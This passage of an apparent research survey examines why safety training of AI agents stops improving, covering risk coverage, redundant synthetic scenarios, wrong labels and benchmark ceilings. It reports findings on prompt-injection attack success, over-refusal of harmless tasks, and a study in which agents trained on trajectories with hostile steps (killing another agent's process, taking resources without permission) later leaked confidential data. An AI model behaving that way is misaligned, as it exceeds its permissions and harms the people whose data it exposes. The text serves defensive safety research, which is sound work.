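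As in *Agent-World*, more environments may also have meant more training data. The full set has 2,987 items, about seven per environment. The researchers attribute the improvement to the variety of environments rather than additional practice, but they don't report a run with 100 environments and the full number of items.

### How to restart a flat curve

If results have plateaued because the scenarios lack new kinds of risk or environment, adding a new kind should improve results again, while adding the same number of scenarios of the existing kinds should not. The improvement should be clearest on tests of the new kind, since an old test may not include it.

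Adding a new kind of risk should help more if it differs a lot from the kinds already covered. SafeAgent's models lost only a few points when a type of harm was missing from training, so adding that type back would help only a little. Unfulfilled obligations differ more from the other risks. Feng and colleagues found that a guard trained to recognize unsafe behavior missed nearly all of them, so adding examples of them to its training should help much more.

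Covering new kinds of risk needn't be expensive. Mou and colleagues report costs of about 59 cents to build an environment and 5 cents to create an attack within one. But their generator starts from tasks in two existing datasets and uses six fixed styles of attack. Running it for longer won't produce environments from fields that neither dataset includes, or new styles of attack, so someone has to add those to its inputs.

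A fair comparison would take two copies of an agent that has stopped improving and give them equal amounts of extra training, one on the old kinds of risk and the other on new kinds. If only the new kinds helped, that would support the coverage explanation. If the old kinds also helped, either the plateau was not real or the agent had needed more training. If neither helped, even on tests of the new kinds, something other than coverage would have to be the cause.

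## Whether new scenarios repeat old ones

A set of scenarios can cover some risks many times and others not at all. The *AgentAlign* dataset has 4,956 harmful requests, an average of about 77 for each of 64 types of harm. In all of them the user asks for something malicious, so the dataset has no scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in an email (a prompt injection) or an agent is careless with an honest user's task. An agent trained on this dataset might learn a lot more from its first prompt injection than from another request for a phishing campaign, which would probably teach it very little.

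Redundancy, unlike coverage, is how much the examples in a pool repeat one another. An agent trained on a redundant pool may still need more practice with familiar risks, but the new examples have to differ from the old ones in ways that matter for training.

### What a repetitive pool is worth

The correction for families of similar test cases also applies to training data. Suppose a generator writes m scenarios from each of K templates, for a total of N = Km. If ρ is the similarity between scenarios from the same template, and different templates have nothing in common, the effective sample size is

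N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, every scenario counts in full. When ρ is 1, the scenarios from each template are copies of one another, so the pool is worth only K examples. Replacing N with Km gives

N_eff = K / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

As m grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and N_eff approaches its upper limit, K/ρ. A fixed list of templates is therefore enough to cause a plateau, even if every label is correct and the test and training method are faultless. Doubling the number of templates doubles this limit. Deleting duplicates saves training time but doesn't raise the limit.

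In training, two examples are similar if they push the model in the same direction. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) splits each example's gradient into a part common to all text, one that depends on meaning and one that depends on wording. After the common part is removed, ρ is the share of the remaining gradient energy that comes from meaning. When a model trains on many versions of the same text, the wording parts tend to cancel out and the meaning part remains, so further versions add almost nothing new.

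Their version of the formula assumes random draws instead of equal numbers per template, so (N − 1)/K_eff replaces m − 1. K_eff is the effective number of templates, 1/Σw², where w is each template's share of the pool. If half of 240 templates supplied 90% of the scenarios, the 240 would be equivalent to 146 equally common templates.

### Thousands of requests from 240 chains

To build their dataset, Zhang and colleagues defined 42 abstract actions, such as searching the web, managing files and sending an email. For each type of harm, they then used a language model to generate chains of one to five actions that could cause it. They reviewed the chains by hand and kept 240. One chain for plagiarism consists of searching the web, managing files and creating a post.

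The pipeline then replaces each abstract action with a specific simulated tool. A web search, for example, can use Google, Bing, Brave or Baidu. A chain with three steps and four possible tools at each step would have 4³ = 64 versions, although most chains have fewer because there are only 86 tools for the 42 actions. A language model writes requests for a sample of these versions, five at a time, with instructions to vary the tone, setting and details. Automatic checks and some trimming to balance the mix left the 4,956 harmful requests, about 21 per chain. The pipeline produced another 9,783 harmless requests from the same chains.

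Requests from the same chain must overlap to some degree, since swapping Google for Bing doesn't change why copying someone's article is wrong, but nobody has measured how much. The table shows what harmful requests from 240 chains would be worth at two assumed values of ρ.

| Harmful requests | Requests per chain | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 240 |
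| 1,200 | 5 | 400 | 857 |
| 4,956 (actual dataset) | 21 | 458 | 1,671 |
| 9,912 | 41 | 469 | 1,971 |
| 24,000 | 100 | 475 | 2,202 |
| Unlimited | – | 480 | 2,400 |

If ρ is 0.5, the actual dataset is equivalent to about 460 independent requests, and doubling it would add only 11. If ρ is 0.1, it is equivalent to about 1,670, and doubling it would add about 300. Qiu's figure of 0.74 for variants of a math problem is based on test results, and may differ from how similar the variants are as training examples.

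A plateau like this could easily be mistaken for an agent's natural limit. In the earlier power-law example, the invented agent falls for 35% of attacks after 500 independent examples. If all its training scenarios came from 240 templates, that rate would never drop below about 35% with ρ = 0.5, or about 24% with ρ = 0.1.

These effective sizes may be too high, because different chains can overlap. Zhang and colleagues let the same chain serve several types of harm, and the target response to every harmful request is a refusal. In *Safety at One Shot*, 256 chat refusals each pushed the model in nearly the same direction, and refusals by agents may do the same.

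Feng and colleagues' training set for finding missing actions is much less repetitive by this measure. It has 40,000 trajectories from 10,000 templates, so at ρ = 0.5 it would be worth 16,000 independent examples. That may be one reason their guard was still improving at 40,000 trajectories. But more trajectories from the same templates could add the equivalent of at most 4,000 independent examples, so much further improvement from added data would require new templates.

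### What AgentAlign achieved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and their 176 harmless counterparts. The table shows percentages before and after training. The task score gives partial credit for incomplete work.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
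| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

These are large gains with modest over-refusal, but they don't show whether the models needed all 4,956 harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues only tested removing whole components of the dataset, and they report no results for smaller or larger versions of it. Qwen lost most of its safety gain without the harmful requests, and its score on harmless tasks fell to around 35% without the harmless ones.

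They also warn that too much training made models overfit to the safety examples and refuse harmless requests, and they recommend about one pass through the data. A repetitive pool would make overfitting more likely, because at ρ = 0.5, one pass over 4,956 requests is a bit like 11 passes over 458 independent ones. But models can overfit to varied data too, so the warning is weak evidence of redundancy.

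### How to measure repetition

Developers usually look for repeated scenarios by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A simple way to remove repetition is to delete one scenario from any pair whose similarity is above a threshold.

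*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the Ling language models, applied this method to synthetic instructions and answers. The data, especially the code, tended to repeat the same response patterns. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% did not harm the model's core abilities. This is consistent with a redundant dataset, but removing 20% of a varied one might also do little visible harm. Under a power law with α = 0.3, it would raise the removable error by only about 7%. The result would be stronger evidence of redundancy if removing a random 20% had hurt the model.

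Other measures describe the pool as a whole. The Vendi score starts with a table of the similarities between all n scenarios and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1, and the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score equals 1 if all the scenarios are identical and n if none resembles any other, but it can differ a lot from the effective sample size. In an idealized version of the AgentAlign pool, with a similarity of 0.5 within chains and 0 between them, the Vendi score is about 1,980 and the effective sample size is 458. Doubling the pool raises the Vendi score to about 2,910 but the effective sample size only to 469. The Vendi score keeps growing with each new variation, even when the average lesson from each chain is already clear.

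Average distance between scenarios is even less useful for detecting repetition. With 240 equally common templates, fewer than one pair in 200 shares a template, however large the pool gets, so the average hardly changes as the pool fills with near-copies. The distance from each scenario to its nearest neighbor is more informative, because it shrinks as each template produces more scenarios.

Kazdan and colleagues use nearest neighbors to estimate the effective number of templates. They take a sample of n texts and estimate q, the share with at least one near-copy in the sample, from the average similarity between nearest neighbors. Then

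K_eff ≈ (n − 1) / (−log(1 − q))

For example, if 87.5% of a sample of 500 scenarios had a near-copy, the pool would behave as if it were built from about 240 templates. The estimate depends on knowing how similar two near-copies typically are, which a developer would have to measure using known examples.

In a large collection of educational web pages, a nearest-neighbor comparison showed near-copies becoming more common at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a synthetic collection, the acceleration began at about a tenth of that size. Pools of safety scenarios are far smaller than either collection, but they draw on a much narrower range of subjects.

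Comparing gradients takes more compute, but it comes closest to measuring what a model learns. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents, translated or lightly garbled them, and compared the gradients of the original and altered versions. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they pointed in similar directions.

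The same pool can therefore be more redundant for a stronger model. If ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the ceiling for 240 chains would fall from 2,400 to 480. Translated scenarios, such as many in *SingGuard-NSFA*, would also teach a stronger model less about risk, though they might still help it recognize danger in other languages.

Gradient scores can also miss redundancy if they are computed separately for each example. *AgentDoG 1.5* selects examples for its guard this way, so two copies of a useful example would both score highly.

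### Equal size, different variety

Math training provides the most controlled comparison. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) started with the training set of GSM8K, which has about 7,500 grade-school math problems. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite some of these problems to make seven synthetic sets, each about as large as the original. The narrowest set used 0.1% of the original problems, with about 1,000 versions of each, and the broadest used 10%, with about ten versions of each.

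They compared each set with a reference set made by rewriting every original problem once. Their diversity measure asks how far the examples in a set G would have to move, on average, to match the whole reference set H. This is the Wasserstein distance, W₁(G, H). Some of that distance would remain even if each example could move to its nearest neighbor in H. The rest arises because examples crowd around a few neighbors and leave other parts of H unmatched. The score uses only this second part:

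diversity = exp(−(W₁(G, H) − d)/κ)

Here d is the average distance to the nearest neighbor, and κ is the average distance between two examples in H. A score of 1 means no crowding.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each set. Across the seven sets, accuracy on the GSM8K test had a correlation of 0.97 with the diversity score. Accuracy had no significant correlation with how closely the examples resembled the reference problems. The sets were nearly equal in size, so the number of examples can't explain the differences in accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, the narrowest set would be equivalent to about 15 independent problems and the broadest to about 1,360.

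However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of redundancy from that of poor coverage. A set built from only about seven seeds has a thousand versions of each problem and also lacks most kinds of problem in the test, and either could lower accuracy. Isolating redundancy would have required keeping the kinds of problem the same and varying only the number of seeds within each kind.

Several standard clustering methods also missed the repetition, finding no clear groups in the embeddings even though the researchers had built the sets from groups of rewrites. A near-duplicate filter could similarly miss safety scenarios that share a structure but differ in names, settings and tools.

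### Do overlapping environments explain slower gains?

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with 842 tools and trained three Qwen3 models on random selections of 50 and 75 environments, then on all 85. Scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose at each step, but they rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The researchers suggest that the second gain was smaller because the later additions may have had more overlapping tool logic or task structures.

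The first step added 25 environments and the second added 10. If every environment were equally useful, the first gain would be 2.5 times as large as the second. If each doubling of the number of environments brought the same gain, the first gain would be 3.2 times as large. Xu and colleagues say only that the first gain was larger, so the later environments may have been just as useful as the earlier ones.

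The last step also adds too few environments to measure its effect reliably. Training on all 85 environments raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 33.5% to 48.5%, an average of 0.18 percentage points per environment. At that rate, ten more environments would add 1.8 points, but each score on the 800-case test has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

Comparing separate projects gives a slightly stronger hint of redundancy. Xu and colleagues tested their models against ones trained with two other pipelines, EnvScaler and AWM.

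| Pipeline | Environments | Training tasks | Average on four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | Average on four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

The pool with the fewest environments did best, so adding hundreds of environments doesn't guarantee a better agent. The extra environments may have repeated one another, but the pipelines also differ in task quality and training method. These results are for ordinary tasks, not safety tasks.

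### Pools that keep growing usefully

Some generators seem able to add variety for longer. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated personal computers with websites, files and other services, and generated 341 long tasks for agents to carry out on them. A language model sorted the tasks into 134 subject areas and 91 types. The number of categories kept rising as the sample grew to all 341 tasks, without clear saturation, and the average distance between tasks stayed stable.

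This is weak evidence against redundancy in larger pools. The pool had fewer than three tasks per subject area, which left little room for repetition, whereas AgentAlign has about 21 harmful requests per chain. A generator with fixed templates would also produce a stable average distance. The environments had greater nearest-neighbor distances than those of CUA-Gym, another synthetic collection (0.25 compared with 0.20), but that comparison doesn't show how the distances change as the pool grows.

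The pipeline is also designed to avoid repetition. It selects the task proposals least similar to those already accepted or in development, and requests a new user profile when one is too similar to an earlier profile. So the results may show that a developer can delay redundancy by selecting for variety, even if an ordinary generator would have started repeating itself sooner. The researchers tested the effect of removing each of five quality checks, but not the effect of removing the selection for variety.

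Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested repetition more directly in *Cyber-Zero*. They trained agents for capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants exploit weaknesses in a program to find hidden text. To create the training trajectories, one language model played the contestant and another played the computer, using a published solution to guide its responses. They trained models on one, two or three trajectories per task, keeping the tasks the same.

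Training on more trajectories from the same tasks helped. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level challenges, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of tasks after training on one trajectory per task and 9.9% after training on three. The difference is only eight tasks out of 192 and could be chance, but Zhuo and colleagues report improvements on all three of their benchmarks. Some of the gain may have come from longer training.

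The gain would fit the redundancy explanation even if all of it came from the extra trajectories. Going from one example per template to three multiplies the effective size by 3/(1 + 2ρ), which is 1.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.5 when ρ is 0.1. The formula predicts a plateau only with many examples per template. Going from 20 to 60 at ρ = 0.5 would raise the effective size by about 3%.

New tasks helped too. With three trajectories per task, training on all the tasks instead of 10% of them raised the same model's score on the easier InterCode-CTF from 58.2% to 73.6%. The untrained model scored 60.4%, so training on the smallest set didn't help. Because this gain and the one from extra trajectories were measured on different tests, they don't show whether a new task helps more than another run through an old one.

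### What redundancy predicts

If redundancy causes a plateau, removing near-duplicates should barely affect the agent's safety. With AgentAlign's numbers and ρ = 0.5, a developer could delete half the harmful requests from every chain and lose only about 4% of the effective sample size. Deleting half the chains instead would leave the same number of requests but halve the effective sample size. Keeping some chains for every type of harm would let the developer test redundancy without also removing whole categories of risk. Both versions of the agent should receive the same number of training updates.

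Safety curves from pools with different numbers of templates should also coincide when plotted against effective size. At ρ = 0.5, for example, 457 requests from 457 different chains should make an agent about as safe as 4,800 requests from 240 chains. If no single value of ρ fit all the curves for a given model, repetition within templates couldn't be the whole explanation.

Kazdan and colleagues did something similar with language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, drawing training documents, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million distinct documents. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones, so results from small models were misleading when used to forecast those of larger models. After correcting for the effective pool size, which they estimated from nearest neighbors, the researchers predicted the models' loss with an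 average error of 0.9%. Their repeats were exact copies, though, which are much easier to account for than 21 different requests based on the same chain. No known study has made the equivalent comparison for agent safety.

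## Whether wrong labels set the limit

A pool of scenarios can cover every risk with little repetition and still stop making an agent safer because some of its examples are wrong. In a guard model's training data, a wrong example is a trajectory with the wrong verdict, while in an agent model's, it is a careless or harmful target action, or a refusal where the agent should have helped. Which examples are wrong matters more than how many in determining whether the errors slow learning or stop it.

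### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a guard has only two labels to learn, and chance flips a fraction η of them in its training set. Write "safe" as +1 and "unsafe" as −1. Over many trajectories of one kind, with true label y, the average training label is

(1 − η)·y + η·(−y) = (1 − 2η)·y

The average still points the right way, but the signal is weaker. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a signal that is 1 − 2η times as strong takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to detect equally well. N noisy examples are therefore worth about

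N_eff = N(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give this formula and trace the idea to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988.

If 7% of labels are wrong at random, the set loses about 26% of its value, and 35% more examples would make up for it. Under the power law with α = 0.3, the removable error rises by about 9%. The set loses 64% of its value if 20% of labels are wrong, and 96% if 40% are. Even so, adding examples keeps reducing the error as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

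The formula assumes yes-or-no labels and training that corrects for the noise, so it is only a rough guide for an agent that imitates whole actions. The formula may also be too pessimistic. When Subramanyam and colleagues corrupted the text used to train translation and language models, the effective amount of data fell by a smaller proportion than quality did.

Errors that always fall on the same kind of case affect a guard differently from random errors. Suppose a generator always labels skipping a required approval as safe, and such cases make up 5% of both the training set and a correctly labeled test set. The table compares a guard trained on this data with one trained on correct labels and one trained with 5% of labels flipped at random. It assumes α = 0.3, no other floor, and a guard that has fully learned the wrong rule by 500 examples.

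| Training examples | Error, correct labels | Error, 5% wrong at random | Error, approval cases always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 30.0% | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| 5,000 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 19.3% |
| 50,000 | 7.5% | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| 500,000 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 8.6% |

Both noisy sets have the same share of wrong labels. The random wrong labels raise the error rate by 2 points at the start and almost nothing at the end, while the wrong labels on approval cases add 5 points that remain however much of the same data is added. A real guard might even get worse with more data. If earlier training had already taught it to treat skipping an approval as dangerous, it would classify these cases correctly at first and then learn to get them wrong.

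If the same generator labeled the test, it would mark skipped approvals as safe there too, and the guard would appear to improve all the way to 3.6%.

Wrong labels create a floor on the model's error rate if they outnumber right ones for some kind of case the model can recognize, even when the errors aren't perfectly consistent. An overall labeling error rate of 7% could therefore be nearly harmless or set a hard limit, depending on whether the errors are concentrated in such cases.

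### Measuring the two kinds of error

Khan and Misri (2026) compared scattered and concentrated errors directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a small classifier that reads a message and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labeled all 2,818 training examples. They replaced some of these labels with wrong ones, then tested the classifier on 1,065 other items with unaltered labels.

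With 10% of labels replaced at random, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, well within the noise. With 20% it fell by 3.4 points, and with 40% by 8.7. In another run, 20% of labels were again replaced, but each option was always replaced with the one that well-trained classifiers most often confused with it. Accuracy then fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors at the same rate.

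The two-class formula fits the 20% result fairly well. Under the formula, the noisy set is worth about 1,010 correct examples, and the classifier trained on 987 examples with their original labels scored 4.2 points below the one trained on the full set. At 40% noise, the formula predicts a drop of more than 12 points, which is too large. Random errors probably do less damage when there are more than two classes, because they are spread across several wrong labels and the right label remains the most common.

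Even the concentrated errors left 80% of each option's labels correct, so in theory more data would eventually overcome them. Khan and Misri added noise only at the full dataset size and ran each version once, so they measured greater harm from concentrated errors but did not establish a limit that more data couldn't overcome. Their design may also exaggerate the difference, since they used the test items to choose which wrong labels to substitute.

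A further check suggests that language models' real mistakes are closer to the concentrated kind. A model from a different family relabeled the test items and disagreed with the original label on 3.5% of them. In 16 of its 33 disagreements over multiple-choice items, it picked the same confusable option that the experiment had used as the wrong label.

### How noisy safety data are

Few projects have had people check their generated safety data. Zhang and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge 100 of AgentAlign's instructions, half harmful and half harmless. An instruction failed if it didn't reflect the intention of its category or had an obvious logical flaw. At least two reviewers passed 93 of the instructions, and all three passed 88.

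If the other 7% were random label errors, they would reduce the dataset's value by about a quarter. But because the sample had only 100 items, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, which would mean a loss of 13% to 47%. Not every failure is a wrong label, since an agent still learns something useful from refusing a clumsily written harmful request. The review also covered only the instructions, but the agent learns by imitating the responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals and Mistral-Large produced the harmless trajectories, with automatic checks to discard wrong refusals and wrong compliance.

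For SafeAgent, Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic judge with people using Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On safety, κ was 0.512 between the judge and people and 0.625 between one person and another. If both raters called half of the actions safe, those values would mean they agreed on about 76% and 81% of cases.

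The judge was therefore somewhat less reliable than a person, though the margins of error (about 0.07 on each figure) overlap. The human figure is the bigger problem for cleaning the data, because if people disagree on one action in five, some scenarios have no settled right answer, even with more reviewers.

In SafeAgent, an automatic judge also chose the actions that the agent would imitate. When the judge rejected a safe action, the agent tried again, but when it accepted an unsafe one, that action went into the training set. In a scenario where the agent hardly ever found a safe action, ten attempts gave the judge ten chances to accept an unsafe one. Wrong targets would then collect in the hardest scenarios, a pattern that sets a floor on the agent's error rate.

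Zhou and colleagues checked their test results by rescoring the command-line scenarios with other judges. When GPT-5-chat replaced GPT-4o, the safety scores of two trained models fell by only 2 points each. Two language models may share blind spots, so the researchers also scored the agents with fixed rules that detect dangerous commands. These scores also showed large gains, but for the trained agents they were 17 to 21 points higher than GPT-4o's. The rules cover only five kinds of dangerous command, so they would miss careless actions of any other kind.

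### Filtering an agent's training data

*AgentDoG 1.5* provides the most direct evidence on an agent model. The Shanghai laboratory's generator first wrote a harmless trajectory, then inserted a risk into the tool description, the user's request, the tool call or the tool's output. A language model then wrote a safe response. This produced 32,787 pairs of trajectories.

The laboratory's guard checked the safe trajectory in each pair. A trajectory passed only if the agent recognized the source of danger, refused or neutralized it, avoided unsafe tool calls, continued with the harmless part of the task where possible, and left nothing harmful in its final answer. The guard kept 28,705 trajectories and rejected 4,082, about one in eight.

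The laboratory then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 50,000 harmless tool-use trajectories from public datasets, either alone, with the unfiltered safety data, or with the filtered safety data. Agent Security Bench tests several kinds of attack, including prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory. AgentDyn tests prompt injection in changing environments. All figures in the table are percentages.

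| Measure | Untrained | Harmless data only | With unfiltered safety data | With filtered safety data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 57.49 | 45.61 | 31.91 | 20.32 |
| AgentHarm, refusals (higher is better) | 28.41 | 27.84 | 62.50 | 75.00 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe responses (higher is better) | 34.37 | 49.25 | 49.32 | 53.23 |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success (lower is better) | 90.39 | 85.24 | 34.72 | 23.82 |
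| AgentDojo, attack success (lower is better) | 10.48 | 4.84 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| AgentDyn, attack success (lower is better) | 12.08 | 9.75 | 2.46 | 0.97 |

Training on the smaller, filtered set gave better results on every measure except attack success on AgentDojo, where the difference was about one attack in 629. Some of the low attack success rates may reflect a less capable agent, since every trained version completed far fewer of AgentDojo's harmless tasks than the untrained model.

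The Agent-SafetyBench row looks most like a plateau caused by bad data. Adding 32,787 unfiltered safety trajectories raised the share of safe responses by 0.07 points over harmless data alone, but removing an eighth of the same data raised the score by 4 points. A developer who saw only the first result would conclude that safety data had stopped helping on this test.

These gains are larger than removing random errors would explain. If all 4,082 rejected trajectories were random errors, the unfiltered set would be equivalent to about 18,500 correct examples under the two-class formula, and filtering would have increased the effective size by a factor of 1.55. With α = 0.3, that should cut the removable error by about 12%. But the AgentHarm harm score fell by 36% and attack success on Agent Security Bench fell by 31%. The reductions may have been larger because the rejected trajectories were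 wrong in similar ways and had been teaching the agent a bad rule.

Another possibility is that many of the rejected trajectories weren't mislabeled. A trajectory in which the agent refused the attack but also abandoned the user's task would fail the filter for being unhelpful, even though it was safe. Removing such cases doesn't obviously explain why the agent refused more harmful requests afterwards, but the experiment can't rule it out. The experiment would have been more informative if the laboratory had also tested removing 4,082 trajectories at random, or had people read a sample of the rejects. The table also gives only one result per training set, and the difference in refusals is 22 of AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks. That is more than test noise would usually produce, but a second training run might have given a smaller gap.

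Some errors probably remained after filtering. On ATBench, the laboratory's standard 4-billion-parameter guard misses about a fifth of the unsafe trajectories. The guards were also trained on trajectories from a closely related pipeline, so filtering would miss any mistake that the generator and the guard share.

### Tendencies that survive filtering

Some harmful training signals may not be in any label. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent sometimes did something hostile, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. In one, an agent analyzing students' quiz results lowers the priority of an unrelated program to free up computing power. Gemini then made a second dataset by removing the hostile steps, and a third by writing new trajectories that were harmless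 from the start.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and gave it an Anthropic test in which an agent can leak confidential information. Nothing in the training data was about leaking. The table also includes a version of the harmless dataset written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset.

| Training data | Runs in which the agent leaked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.6% |
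| Hostile trajectories | 24.9% |
| The same, with hostile steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the hostile steps made no measurable difference. The filtered dataset was clean by any check of individual actions, yet the agent trained on it leaked about five times as often as the untrained model. Dixit concludes that the generator's hostile instructions left traces throughout each trajectory, perhaps in the choice or order of tools, but the experiment doesn't identify them. Cutting steps out of a trajectory also leaves odd gaps, which the agent may have learned from.

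This matters for safety training because its data generators deliberately produce misbehavior. SafeAgent keeps the record of a run up to the unsafe action and replaces that action with a safe one. The risk may be smaller there, because the agent learns to produce only the safe action and reads the earlier steps as context. Dixit's agent, by contrast, learned to imitate whole sequences of tool calls, with no examples of recognizing a danger and avoiding it.

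The effect was also narrow, since none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests and blackmail stayed below 3%. The leaking result comes from repeated runs of a single prompt on a single base model, so different wording could change it considerably. Dixit used only one dataset size, so we don't know whether ten times as much filtered data would make the agent leak more. If it did, safety would decline as the dataset grew, even though every label was correct.

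### Checking labels before training

Guard training offers the clearest comparison of checked and unchecked labels. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) trained guards to enforce specific policies, such as never revealing an employee's GPS location. For each example, a generator received a label and wrote a borderline case to fit it. Another model then defended the label to two judges in up to two rounds of argument. The example passed only if both judges agreed with the label. Otherwise, the generator rewrote the case to address their objections.

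The generator sometimes got its own labels badly wrong. When asked for a conversation that reveals no employee's location, it wrote one that lists three technicians' names and coordinates. Both judges rejected it. In the rewritten version, the company's assistant declines to give the technicians' locations and offers the locations of two service centers instead.

The table shows the accuracy of guards trained on data from three versions of the pipeline. People wrote or annotated the first test and verified the labels of the second.

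| How the pipeline checked labels | Human test | Synthetic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| No checking | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticizing and revising its own work | 53% | 65% |

Guessing would score 50% with two balanced labels, so the guard learned very little from the unchecked data. Self-criticism didn't help, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a policy repeats the misunderstanding when it reviews its own work. Separate judges can catch more errors, although here they used the same model as the generator and differed only in their instructions.

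Improving labels at a roughly constant dataset size therefore made a large difference, with about 1,000 examples per policy in the main experiments. But better labels may not explain the whole gain, because during debate the generator also rewrites disputed cases to fit their labels, which could make them clearer or more realistic. Wrong labels are also most likely in borderline cases, so a pool of ordinary scenarios might gain less from the same checks.

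The labeling model's limits don't always carry over to the guard. GPT-5-mini generated and judged all the data, yet a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano matched or beat it on all four human tests. On the test of recognizing health advice, GPT-4.1-nano scored 89% and GPT-5-mini scored 73%. Feng and colleagues got a similar result when they set the list of missing actions before writing each trajectory.

The closest comparison for agents uses ordinary computer tasks rather than safety scenarios. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues removed their five quality checks one at a time, generated new training data each time and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on it. The scores are percentages averaged over four tests.

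| Training data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.25 |
| All five checks | 31.86 |
| Without agreement between judges | 22.56 |
| Without rejecting tasks that count as complete at the start | 24.08 |
| Without the difficulty check | 26.37 |
| Without pressing a judge to change its verdict | 27.91 |
| Without requiring one successful attempt | 29.26 |

The first check requires a scoring program and two model judges to agree on all six trial runs of a task. Dropping it eliminated nearly all the benefit of training, and dropping the second check was almost as bad. Both checks catch faulty scoring programs. The pipeline uses these programs to pick the successful runs that the agent imitates, so a faulty one can lead the agent to imitate a failed run.

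Wrong labels weren't the only problem, since removing the difficulty check, which is unrelated to correctness, lowered the score by 5.5 points. The pattern also varied between tests. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, the model trained with all five checks scored slightly below the untrained one. Each row also involves newly generated tasks, so some of the differences could be luck.

### Correcting labels at a fixed size

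If wrong labels cause a plateau, correcting them should make the agent safer without any new scenarios. None of the agent experiments tested exactly this. *AgentDoG 1.5* deleted suspect trajectories, and *Agent World Model in the Wild* generated new tasks.

A good first test would use the laboratory's 4,082 rejected trajectories. People could correct the wrong ones and put them all back. The developer could then train one agent on the original 32,787 trajectories and another on the corrected set, with the same number of updates. At SafeAgent's rates for human annotation, the corrections would cost about $24,000 to $31,000.

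Training a third agent on a larger uncorrected set would help distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. If 7% of labels were wrong at random, correcting them should help about as much as adding 35% more data of the same quality. If the errors were systematic, the agent trained on corrected labels should outperform the one trained on uncorrected labels no matter how large the uncorrected set was, mostly on the kinds of cases the generator had mislabeled. People would have to label the test independently, because a test that repeated the generator's mistakes would count the corrected agent's improvements as errors.

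## Whether the test or the training method has reached its limit

An agent's safety score can stop improving even when new scenarios are varied, correctly labeled and still useful. The agent may already score as high as the test allows, or the training method may be unable to turn more scenarios into safer behavior. Better data wouldn't raise the score in either case.

### Tests with no room left

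Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,353 generated tasks, using different methods to score their attempts. Two of the resulting agents had a harm score of 0% on AgentHarm, but on Agent-SafetyBench one behaved unsafely in 29.4% of cases and the other in 16.3%. Judged by AgentHarm alone, they would have seemed equally safe, with nothing left to learn.

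AgentDojo also has little room left to show improvement. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, only 0.53% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the agent trained on unfiltered safety data, so no later improvement could exceed about half a percentage point. Showing that the rate had dropped from 0.5% to 0.25% would take about 9,400 test cases per model, 15 times as many as AgentDojo has.

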